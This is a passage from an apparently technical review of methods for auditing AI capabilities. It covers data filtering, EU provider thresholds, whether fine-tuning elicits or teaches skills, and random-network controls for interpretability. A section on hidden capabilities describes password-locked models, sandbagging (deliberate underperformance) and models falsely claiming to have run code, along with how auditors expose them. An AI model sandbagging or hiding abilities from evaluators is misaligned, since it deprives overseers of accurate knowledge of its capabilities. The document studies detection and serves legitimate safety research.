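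Estimates of influence that need less compute have the same weakness. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave different scores when only the order of the training data changed. One example scored high if it came early in training and much lower if it came later.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with a single unfiltered baseline. The random seed is still unlikely to explain their result, because both filters reduced hazardous knowledge without affecting other abilities, and later researchers found the same pattern in models of many sizes. If a capability has appeared in only one training run, an auditor can say that the model has it, but not that the training recipe reliably produces it.

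### Filtering the data or removing the capability later

A developer who knows that a capability depends on an identifiable body of text can remove the text before training. Otherwise the developer has to train the model first and then suppress the capability, restrict access or monitor use. The relevant comparison for testing whether the capability depends on the text is with a model trained without that text.

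In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering training data with removing a capability after training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered out either whole documents or individual tokens. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering was much less effective, with an equivalent fraction of about one-thirtieth.

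They also trained an unfiltered model and then applied a leading method for removing knowledge. To recover the knowledge, the model with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as this model, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. So the advantage of filtering depends heavily on how precisely it finds the relevant text.

No filter finds all the training data that contribute to a capability. Rathi and Radford point out that some data improve a capability without containing knowledge of the subject. They give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases scattered through its English training documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls work on pretraining data powerful but expensive, slow and prone to error, and recommends research on tracing behaviour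 back to training data.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues for keeping hazardous knowledge in the model, on the grounds that a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about the subject. It proposes placing a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining and then teaching the model to refuse hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. Their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing general requests more often.

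Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering makes refusal easier if a developer is willing to refuse a whole subject. But if harmless and dangerous questions within a subject are similar, the model may need to know the subject to tell them apart.

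### Base developers and modifiers

Attribution is also a way to assign responsibility when one company trains a model and another modifies it. Suppose a base model scores 25% on a four-option test of a dangerous skill, which is what guessing would give, and the modified model scores 80%. A random core with the same modification also scores 25%. The 55-point gain disappears if either the modification or the base developer's training is removed. Both were necessary, so it makes no sense to credit one company with 30 points and the other with 25. The random-core control is still useful to a regulator because it shows that the modification alone would not have been enough.

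European Union law uses training compute, rather than evidence of what caused a capability, to decide who is responsible for a modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider under the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), adds that this threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

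The threshold of one third of pretraining compute is a poor guide to who caused a capability. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Training all the weights takes about the same compute per token in both stages, so a modifier could use about 600 times as many tokens before reaching the threshold. Maiwald and colleagues restored the removed ability in their largest model with less than 0.5% of its pretraining compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Even less may be enough if fine-tuning only has to bring out what the base model could already do.

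The rule may be less rigid than the FAQ suggests. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, says the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and calls one third of the compute an indicative criterion. A regulator could therefore argue that a small modification which added a dangerous capability meets the test. The compute threshold is still easier to apply, because a company can usually calculate its own share of compute, while a causal test would require experiments on both the original and the modified model.

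### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who only wants to compare a random-core control's score with the finished model's doesn't need the developer's trained weights. The auditor does need the architecture, the initialisation scheme, the tokeniser, and details such as how the model scales attention scores and normalises its internal states. Publishing a model's weights reveals most of this, but not necessarily how the developer drew the initial values. The simplest solution would be a copy of the model saved before its first training step, along with the code that produced it, so that the auditor can draw other random cores too. A model built from an older trained model has no random starting point of its own.

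The auditor also has to send gradients through the trained model to fit the same adapter or soft prompt to both cores. This requires either the weights or a developer who will run the auditor's code.

The control can require a lot of computation. In ordinary training, roughly a third of the computation produces the outputs, a third carries the error signal back through the layers, and a third calculates how to change the weights. With a frozen core, training the readout avoids most of the last two thirds. Training the input encoding avoids only the last third, because the error signal still has to pass through every layer. Fitting an input encoding around a full-size random core therefore takes about two thirds as much computation per token as training the whole model. An auditor could do this only with far less text than the developer used, and would have to train a complete model on the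 same smaller amount of text for a fair comparison.

The auditor also has to choose data for fitting the trained part. Dangerous examples would create a risk of their own, which the auditor could avoid by using a harmless task that involves the same procedure, such as finding faults in specially written practice programs. A large trained part could also store the answers, but testing it on new cases would reduce this problem.

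The other comparisons require different access. To test the effect of post-training, an auditor needs only the base model, which the developer will normally have kept. Testing the effect of data or seeds requires repeating pretraining, which usually only the developer can afford. An outside auditor will therefore mostly have to study smaller models that the developer trained with the same recipe, and check how consistently the effect appears as model size increases.

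## Whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it

An auditor who only prompts a model may miss abilities it has but does not show. Fine-tuning is a stronger test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes it as one of two common elicitation methods, alongside prompting. But with enough examples, fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability. If a model scores 30% on a test of a dangerous skill and 80% after fine-tuning, the auditor still has to find out whether the original model had the skill.

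The risk depends on whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it, because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with a handful of examples, whereas teaching a missing one takes more data and expertise. Fitting the same trained part to a random core on the same data can help distinguish the two, because it shows how much the procedure alone can produce. Most researchers have instead measured how little training is enough, since the less information the training can have added, the more the model must already have contained.

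### How few parameters are enough

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters and compared the results with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, and the pattern held across task formats, model families and model sizes.

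A hundred parameters at 16-bit precision hold at most 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. That seems too little to encode a complex skill, so the pretrained weights must supply most of it. But the percentages are shares of the gain from full fine-tuning. If much of that gain comes from answering in the expected format, a few parameters could recover half of it by correcting the format. The gain is also measured from the pretrained model's score, so these figures do not show what 100 trained parameters would achieve in a network whose other weights are random.

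The number of parameters needed also depends on how the auditor trains them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) adapts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and compares supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, with reinforcement learning.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
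|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to whether it is right, and that supervised training makes the model store them too. A reward carries less information, but all of it concerns success. An auditor who tried only supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters would greatly underestimate this model's latent ability.

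Some of the 15-point gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. Elsewhere in the paper, under a different evaluation set-up, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems. Format cannot easily explain all of the improvement, though, because training those 13 numbers raised the average score across GSM8K and five harder tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training reached 55.2%.

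In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) adapted a pretrained model without any further gradient training. They made 5,000 versions of the model by adding small random changes to all its weights, kept the 50 that did best on some training problems, and let them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute, although the comparison favours voting, since the models trained by reinforcement learning answered only once. Choosing 50 versions out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits about the task. The random changes contain no information about it, so the rest of the ability must come from the pretrained weights and the voting. Gan and Isola acknowledge that part of the gain comes from better formatting.

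### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring directly how much information training adds. As in the tests of memorisation, losses in bits serve as code lengths. The researcher records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, adds up the losses, and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost under the final model:

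EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here EDL is the excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the update, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. Training may continue for several more passes through the data, but the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

Suppose a model trains on four examples with losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 bits, and its final test loss is 0.4. The training losses add up to 5.0 bits and the total loss on four new examples would be 1.6, so the EDL is 3.4 bits. Suppose a second model also starts at 3.0 and ends at 0.4, but needs 1,000 examples, and its loss averages 2.0 bits when it first sees each one. Its EDL is 2,000 − 400 = 1,600 bits. The second model took in about 470 times as much information to improve by the same amount, so its fine-tuning looks like teaching, while the first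 model's looks like elicitation.

The way EDL changes with the amount of data can also help distinguish eliciting from teaching. If the first model receives 96 more examples at 0.4 bits each, its EDL stays at 3.4 bits, so the EDL per example falls from 0.85 to 0.034 bits. In teaching, EDL per example can rise at first. The second model's loss might fall only from 3.0 to 2.9 bits over its first 100 examples, averaging 2.95. Its EDL would then be 5 bits, or 0.05 per example, compared with 1.6 per example after all 1,000. Donoway and colleagues attribute such a rise to tasks with many separate parts, where a model cannot generalise well until it has seen most of them.

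A low EDL alone is not enough to identify elicitation, so the auditor has to compare it with the improvement in performance. EDL is zero for a model that learns nothing, with a loss of 3.0 bits before and after training, and also for a model that could already do the task perfectly. The comparison matters especially for a random core, which may have a low EDL simply because training failed.

EDL also depends, by definition, on the starting weights and the training algorithm. Suppose the first model trains on the same four examples with a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps. Its losses might be 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2, and further passes might still bring the final loss down to 0.4. The EDL is then 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8 bits, twice as much as before, although the model, data and final performance are the same. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing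 models. This is hard to do with a random core, because the settings that suit a pretrained model may not suit an untrained one.

### Random labels, answer formats and single examples

Donoway and colleagues use simple artificial cases to show what EDL counts. In the first, every label is one of k options chosen at random. Nothing learned from the training labels helps to predict new ones, so the best possible loss is log₂ k bits before and after training. With four options and 1,000 examples, the EDL is 2,000 − 1,000 × 2 = 0. The model may memorise all 1,000 labels, but EDL does not count memorisation, so it complements the counts of memorised bits for adapters. If memorisation makes the model confidently wrong on new examples, the test loss rises and the EDL can become negative.

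The second case shows the difference between learning an answer format and gaining an ability. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary needs about 15.6 bits to encode the answer to a four-option question. Once it has learned that the answer is always A, B, C or D, it needs only 2. If it learns this from one example, its EDL is about 13.6 bits, but its accuracy is still 25%. Format learning can look like rapid progress early in training and hide the rise in EDL per example that indicates teaching. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or standardising the outputs. For a four-option test, the auditor could compare only the probabilities of the four letters.

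Donoway and colleagues also explain why one example can sometimes unlock a capability. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which kind of answer the user wants. An example that rules out all but one of 1,024 equally likely interpretations removes 10 bits of uncertainty. By a standard inequality, a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit on average, so they overstate the case when they suggest that a label with little entropy can supply all 10 bits on average. The explanation still works for language models, because their training examples are usually whole sentences or solutions, which can easily carry 10 bits.

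### Changing what the model knows beforehand

EDL would be more convincing as a test if researchers knew in advance which capabilities a model had. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports controlled experiments showing that the pattern depends causally on whether the model has relevant prior knowledge. Across arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Elicitation sometimes needed only one training example.

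Donoway and colleagues describe an intervention of this kind, in which they first teach a model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measure the EDL of a related target task. Teaching the first skill reduces the target task's information threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It also changes the pattern from rising, which indicates teaching, to falling, which indicates elicitation. When they shuffle the labels, EDL drops to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

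None of the models listed, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories-1B, is untrained. But for this question, teaching one model the skill beforehand is a better control than using a random core, because the two models then differ in one skill, while a random core differs from a pretrained model in everything that pretraining did.

Donoway and colleagues also report how much information an adapter can absorb before it performs worse than full fine-tuning. The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when fine-tuning elicits a capability and more than 1 bit when it teaches one. The teaching limit is close to the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that adapters can memorise, so a shortage of storage could explain it. The elicitation limit is far lower, so it must have another cause. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis of both limits is an open question.

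### Reasoning in larger and smaller models

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* applies the few-examples test to models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The gains in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions were small or negative. A rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's advantage was not simply that training could adjust more weights.

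The paper concludes that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. The result fits that conclusion, but the smaller models' failure is weaker evidence that they lack the ability. Morris and colleagues raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by almost 10 percentage points by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Imitating another model's long solutions may be a poor way to bring out what a small model can do.

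The smaller models also became better at predicting held-out solutions, although their test scores hardly improved or fell. EDL depends on prediction loss, so it would register learning even if the models solved no more problems than before. An auditor assessing a dangerous capability needs to measure both EDL and how many problems the model solves.

### A definition based on what a model can reach

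Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the difference by which behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training, rather than by counting bits. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range. They stress that the type of training does not determine which of these happens. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can extend the range, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model mostly changes probabilities within it.

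Their mathematics shows how large such a change can be. Suppose training maximises a reward R but penalises departures from the original model, with a penalty of strength β. The best possible model then gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the original probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Let a correct answer earn a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and let β be 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model gave a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, the new one does so about 96% of the time. A jump from 0.1% to 96% looks like a new skill, but anyone who sampled the original model a few thousand times would have seen it succeed. If the original probability was 10⁻¹², the same training raises it only to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

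Under this definition, a random core almost never has a latent ability to write text. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, it produces any particular 100-token answer with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. But repeated sampling can't reveal a latent ability on a four-option test, because any model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. The definition works best for tasks with long answers that are easy to check, such as programs.

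The boundary between eliciting a capability and teaching it depends on the compute budget. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach for a person with a laptop but not for a company with a data centre. Li and Liu accept this and say that capability claims are relative to a model, a way of sampling and a compute budget. An auditor could choose the budget of the attackers the audit is concerned with.

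### Models with deliberately hidden capabilities

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden a capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A small amount of fine-tuning revealed the hidden capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several elicitation techniques on models of this type. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden capability, and the paper recommends fine-tuning where auditors can use it.

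These results show that fine-tuning can find abilities that prompting misses, but it may also add ability the model lacked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The team fine-tuned each model on a single example, hoping that so little training would not improve the honest models much. This clearly exposed one password-locked model, but it also improved some honest models, and the paper concludes that false positives would have been difficult to avoid reliably. Training always raised the locked model above the level it reached with the password. Even one example may therefore do more than reveal a hidden ability, unless the password failed to bring out everything the model could already do.

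Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make the comparison with a control more systematic. They study behaviours that a model is capable of but rarely shows, such as claiming to have run code that it did not run. They fine-tune on blatant examples, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. They then divide the resulting behaviour score by the score after training all of them:

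R = score with fraction p trained / score with everything trained

If the model already tends towards the behaviour, training a small fraction of the adapter's parameters should be enough to bring R close to 1. In Qwen3.6-35B, a large search by other researchers found prompts that led the model to fabricate code execution, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters gave an R of 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

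In most of the experiments, training between 3% and 25% of the parameters separated models with a hidden behaviour from those without it. With much smaller fractions, neither kind of model learned anything, and with much larger ones, both learned the behaviour. If an auditor trains all the parameters and the model then misbehaves, this is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour was already there.

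Behaviours also differ in how hard they are to learn. All five models in one experiment struggled to learn a form of laziness, including the one that Kane and colleagues had trained to have it. An auditor who compares two behaviours in one model can therefore mistake an easily learned behaviour for a hidden one. Comparing two models on the same behaviour avoids this, but the auditor needs a similar model that is known to lack the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often their method gives false positives or false negatives, and they studied tendencies, not missing skills.

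### The random-core control

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) report the closest published experiment to a random-core control for elicitation. They measure adaptation by the length of the shortest program they can find that makes a given model reach a given score. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights. A 4,358-bit program, more than half of it ordinary code, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, none of their three pretrained models scored above 29.6%.

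They then applied the same methods to randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of two smaller models. The table gives the best scores for Olmo3-7B.

| Test | Random initial weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.1% | 67.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 26.6% | 68.5% |

Their methods include training every weight, so the first column shows what the whole procedure achieves from an untrained start, not only what it achieves with a random core. The untrained start scores almost nothing on mathematics, so the adaptation data could not have taught the skill alone with these settings. On IFEval, it gets more than a third of the pretrained model's score, because the test checks rules such as "do not use commas", which a text can satisfy without making sense. An auditor who looked only at the 68.5% would give pretraining too much credit.

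In a stricter version, an auditor could fit the same adapter, with the same examples, to the trained core and to a random core of the same architecture. This is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it in this form. The scores below are invented, for a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%.

| Trained core before fine-tuning | Trained core after | Random core after | Interpretation |
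|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 27% | The adapter and data cannot produce the skill without the trained core |
| 30% | 80% | 75% | The adapter and data can produce most of the score with a random core |
| 30% | 32% | 27% | Fine-tuning failed, and the trained core may or may not have the skill |

The second row is the most useful to an auditor. If a random core reaches 75%, the fine-tuned model's 80% is hardly any evidence that the original model had the skill. A random core can score this high when the adapter is large, when the test is easy, or when the trained part can do the task without any core, as adapters could on handwritten digits. A long enough soft prompt could in principle also produce such a score, as it can with Hsu and Lai's random attention layer.

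The first row does not prove elicitation. A pretrained core may lack a skill and still learn it quickly, because pretraining has already taught it the language and many related skills. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained models without hazardous biology text, and these models lacked the knowledge until fine-tuning taught it to them. A random core with the same fine-tuning would almost certainly have done much worse, and an auditor who relied on that difference would have wrongly called the result elicitation.

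To distinguish latent skills from quickly learned ones, an auditor needs a third model that has had ordinary pretraining but lacks the skill. The auditor can get one by filtering the training data, or by taking the model without the extra teaching from the kind of prior-teaching experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe. Such models are usually much smaller than the one under audit. The random core is easier to obtain, and it can still rule out cases where the procedure alone produces the score.

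The control is most informative when fine-tuning is heavy. We can predict without an experiment that a random core will not learn to solve mathematics problems from 29 worked solutions or from training only 13 parameters. The outcome is much harder to predict with a large adapter and hundreds of thousands of examples.

### When a random core fails for the wrong reason

As in the memorisation tests, both cores need a trainable output scale, or the random one may fail only because of its scale. The learning rates are probably a problem too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ when they trained every weight. These rates are typical for adjusting a finished model but far lower than developers normally use to train one from scratch. Better settings might raise the 1.1% on GSM8K, but probably not to anywhere near 67.6%.

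Finding a solution is also harder with a random core. Gan and Isola find that good solutions are dense around large pretrained models but extremely rare around untrained ones. In a small experiment on predicting curves, slight random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on its output. A short training run that succeeds with a trained core may therefore be far too short for a random core, even if a solution exists. Giving the random core more steps makes the comparison fairer to its architecture, but then the two cores are no longer trained in the same way. The auditor could report both results, since equal training shows what this fine-tuning run could have taught, and longer training shows what fine-tuning the same parameters could teach at all.

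The same trained part can work differently on different cores. In the 13-parameter method, the trained numbers adjust mixtures of the strongest directions in each pretrained weight matrix. In a random matrix, the strongest directions have no special connection with language, so the method would be almost bound to fail on a random core. That failure would be little evidence about other adapters of the same size. A standard adapter gives a fairer comparison because it does not take its directions from the core.

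As a safeguard, the auditor can first train the same part, with the same settings, on a task that a random core is known to manage, such as retrieving a value from a list in the prompt. If the random core fails on this task, the auditor should correct the scale, the learning rate or the choice of trained part before drawing any conclusion from a failure on the dangerous skill. For retrieval, the trained part may have to include the input encoding, as it did in Zhong and Andreas's experiments.

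## Whether interpretability findings differ from those on random networks

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals. They might find, for example, a direction in its internal states that tracks whether a request is dangerous. An auditor who finds such a direction needs to know whether training put it there. The auditor can again use a random network as the control, running the same method on it with the same settings. If the random network gives a similar result, the finding is not evidence of learned computation, although it may still correctly describe something both networks do.

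### Saliency maps

Researchers first used this test widely on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that most influenced the output. Many methods compute the map from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ as an example. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. If the map for a deep network hardly changes when the weights do, it can't help explain what the network has learned.

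Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random values all at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively across layers. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to see whether the saliency maps depended on what the network had to learn. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. A method that mainly picks out edges and textures will produce a plausible map for any network, because those features are in the image.

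Later researchers found that the result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with several objects in each picture, where one model learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. It highlighted the object that mattered to each model, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will highlight the same pixels, so a comparison with a random network may not distinguish them.

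The measure of similarity matters too. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the maps of a trained weather model with those of five random copies and with the input. Most entries in these maps are close to zero, which would inflate a rank correlation, so the paper uses ordinary correlation instead.

A network described as random may also keep some of its trained weights. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the "full randomization" of a vision transformer leaves the query, key and value matrices, the position vectors and the normalisation layers at their pretrained values. A map that changes little after this randomization could therefore still reflect learned attention.

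### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the network may represent the property, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They keep the network and change the labels. In the control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar does not help to predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word goes with which tag. They define

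selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on real tags and 70% on random ones, while a larger probe scores 97% and 92%. The larger probe's selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear one. Its 97% is weaker evidence about the network than the linear probe's 95%, because the larger probe could have memorised most of the answers.

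Selectivity does not show where a probe's information came from. A highly selective probe may rely on information that was already in the token vectors and that the rest of the network only passed along. To test this, researchers have to keep the task the same and randomise the network.

### A statistical test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar effect in a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some measurements of the model's internals correlated with whether a film review was positive,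 and a probe predicted this better than chance.

The paper proposes that researchers treat an interpretability finding as a statistical estimate and test it against networks that lack the mechanism in question. They choose a score, such as probe accuracy, compute it for the trained network, and repeat the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

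With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, it is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper says that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the null model randomises all the weights. This is slightly overstated, because up to one random network in twenty would still pass at a threshold of 0.05.

An auditor who tests many layers needs more random networks. BERT-base has 12 layers plus its token vectors, which makes 13 tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by 13, and p can fall that low only with at least 259 random networks.

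The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of pretrained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin when they classify film reviews, but no layer is statistically distinguishable from random copies of BERT.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT remain significantly above the random copies, and their advantage is much smaller than it looks next to a simple baseline.
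- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks keep the pretrained token vectors. The final layers of the trained model do significantly better than the random ones.

The sentiment result arises because the analysis averages the states at all positions in a review, and even a random network gives each word its own fairly stable vector. The average therefore reflects roughly which words occur, and a linear probe on it works much like one trained on word counts, as in Zeng and Lee's experiment with film reviews.

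In the geography test, the probe explains about 45% of the variation in location from the token vectors alone. Random layers reduce this to about 38%, and trained layers raise it only slightly. The difference is still about 25 times the spread that chance would produce, because the random networks give nearly identical results. An auditor should report the size of the improvement as well as the p-value.

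### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a network's internal state x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

There are many more directions d_j than numbers in x, but only a few coefficients z_j are above zero for any one input. The encoder computes the coefficients, and the decoder holds the directions. Researchers call each coefficient and its direction a latent.

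Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight matrix redrawn from a bell curve that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding kept;
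- the model as its developers saved it before the first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the same word had a different vector every time.

A language model wrote an explanation, based on examples, for each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether passages had the right tokens marked. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

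For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the internal states of the random models about as well as those of the trained one. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

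The copies with matched variances resembled the trained model more closely than the model saved before training did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the size of the weights changes greatly during training. These copies therefore retain a little of the effect of training, namely the scale of each matrix. An auditor who used only the initial weights as a control might mistake an effect of scale for a learned feature.

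### What the explanation scores missed

Heap and colleagues expected the latents to differ even where the scores did not, so they used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate each latent. A latent that responds only to the token "Paris" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts, but stayed low in every layer of random models.

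The random models' latents mostly detected single tokens. An explanation such as "responds to the word Paris" is easy to state and check, and it gets a high score. It is also true, but it describes the input more than the network.

However, high entropy alone does not show abstraction. The control with fresh noise for every token had high entropy in all layers because its latents could not respond consistently to any word. A latent is better evidence of learned computation if it has a good explanation and responds to many different tokens.

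Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that text is already sparse, since most concepts are absent from any given sentence, and random layers preserve this sparsity. In the simplest case, the input is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries and the columns of D are directions. A random layer W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can find the same sparse pattern before and after the layer.

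The other possible reason is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and unstructured noise through a small random network. SAEs compressed the sparse inputs far better than the noise inputs, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that the network had added some sparse structure.

They do not settle which cause matters more. Their noise control suggests that the first cause is essential for the explanations, though perhaps not for the sparsity. No language model could describe structure that a network adds to noise, because that structure would not correspond to anything in the text.

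### Better results for trained models in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference with *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B from before and after the model's training, and compared them on several tests.

| Test | Which model's SAEs did better |
|---|---|
| Predicting a labelled concept from a few latents | Trained, clearly |
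| Removing an unwanted association from a classifier | Trained, clearly |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Trained, clearly |
| Automatic explanations | Trained, slightly |
| Disabling one concept's classifier without harming others | Random |

The second test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it confuses profession with gender. The researchers switch off a few latents connected with gender and measure how much better the classifier recognises professions. To succeed, the SAE must separate the two concepts, which single-word detectors can do only partly.

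These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, since both groups found that automatic explanations barely separate trained from random models. Two of the three tests that clearly favour the trained model use concepts that people chose and labelled beforehand. An auditor looking for a particular dangerous concept would normally have such labels, and so can use these two tests.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because they designed the tests to compare SAEs on one model. A probe on the complete internal state reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. The classifiers in the last test therefore started from different accuracies, and the random model's better result there may mean little. Karvonen and colleagues also used the original initial weights, the random version that resembled trained models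 least in Heap and colleagues' experiments, so part of the trained model's advantage may come from the scale of its weights.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

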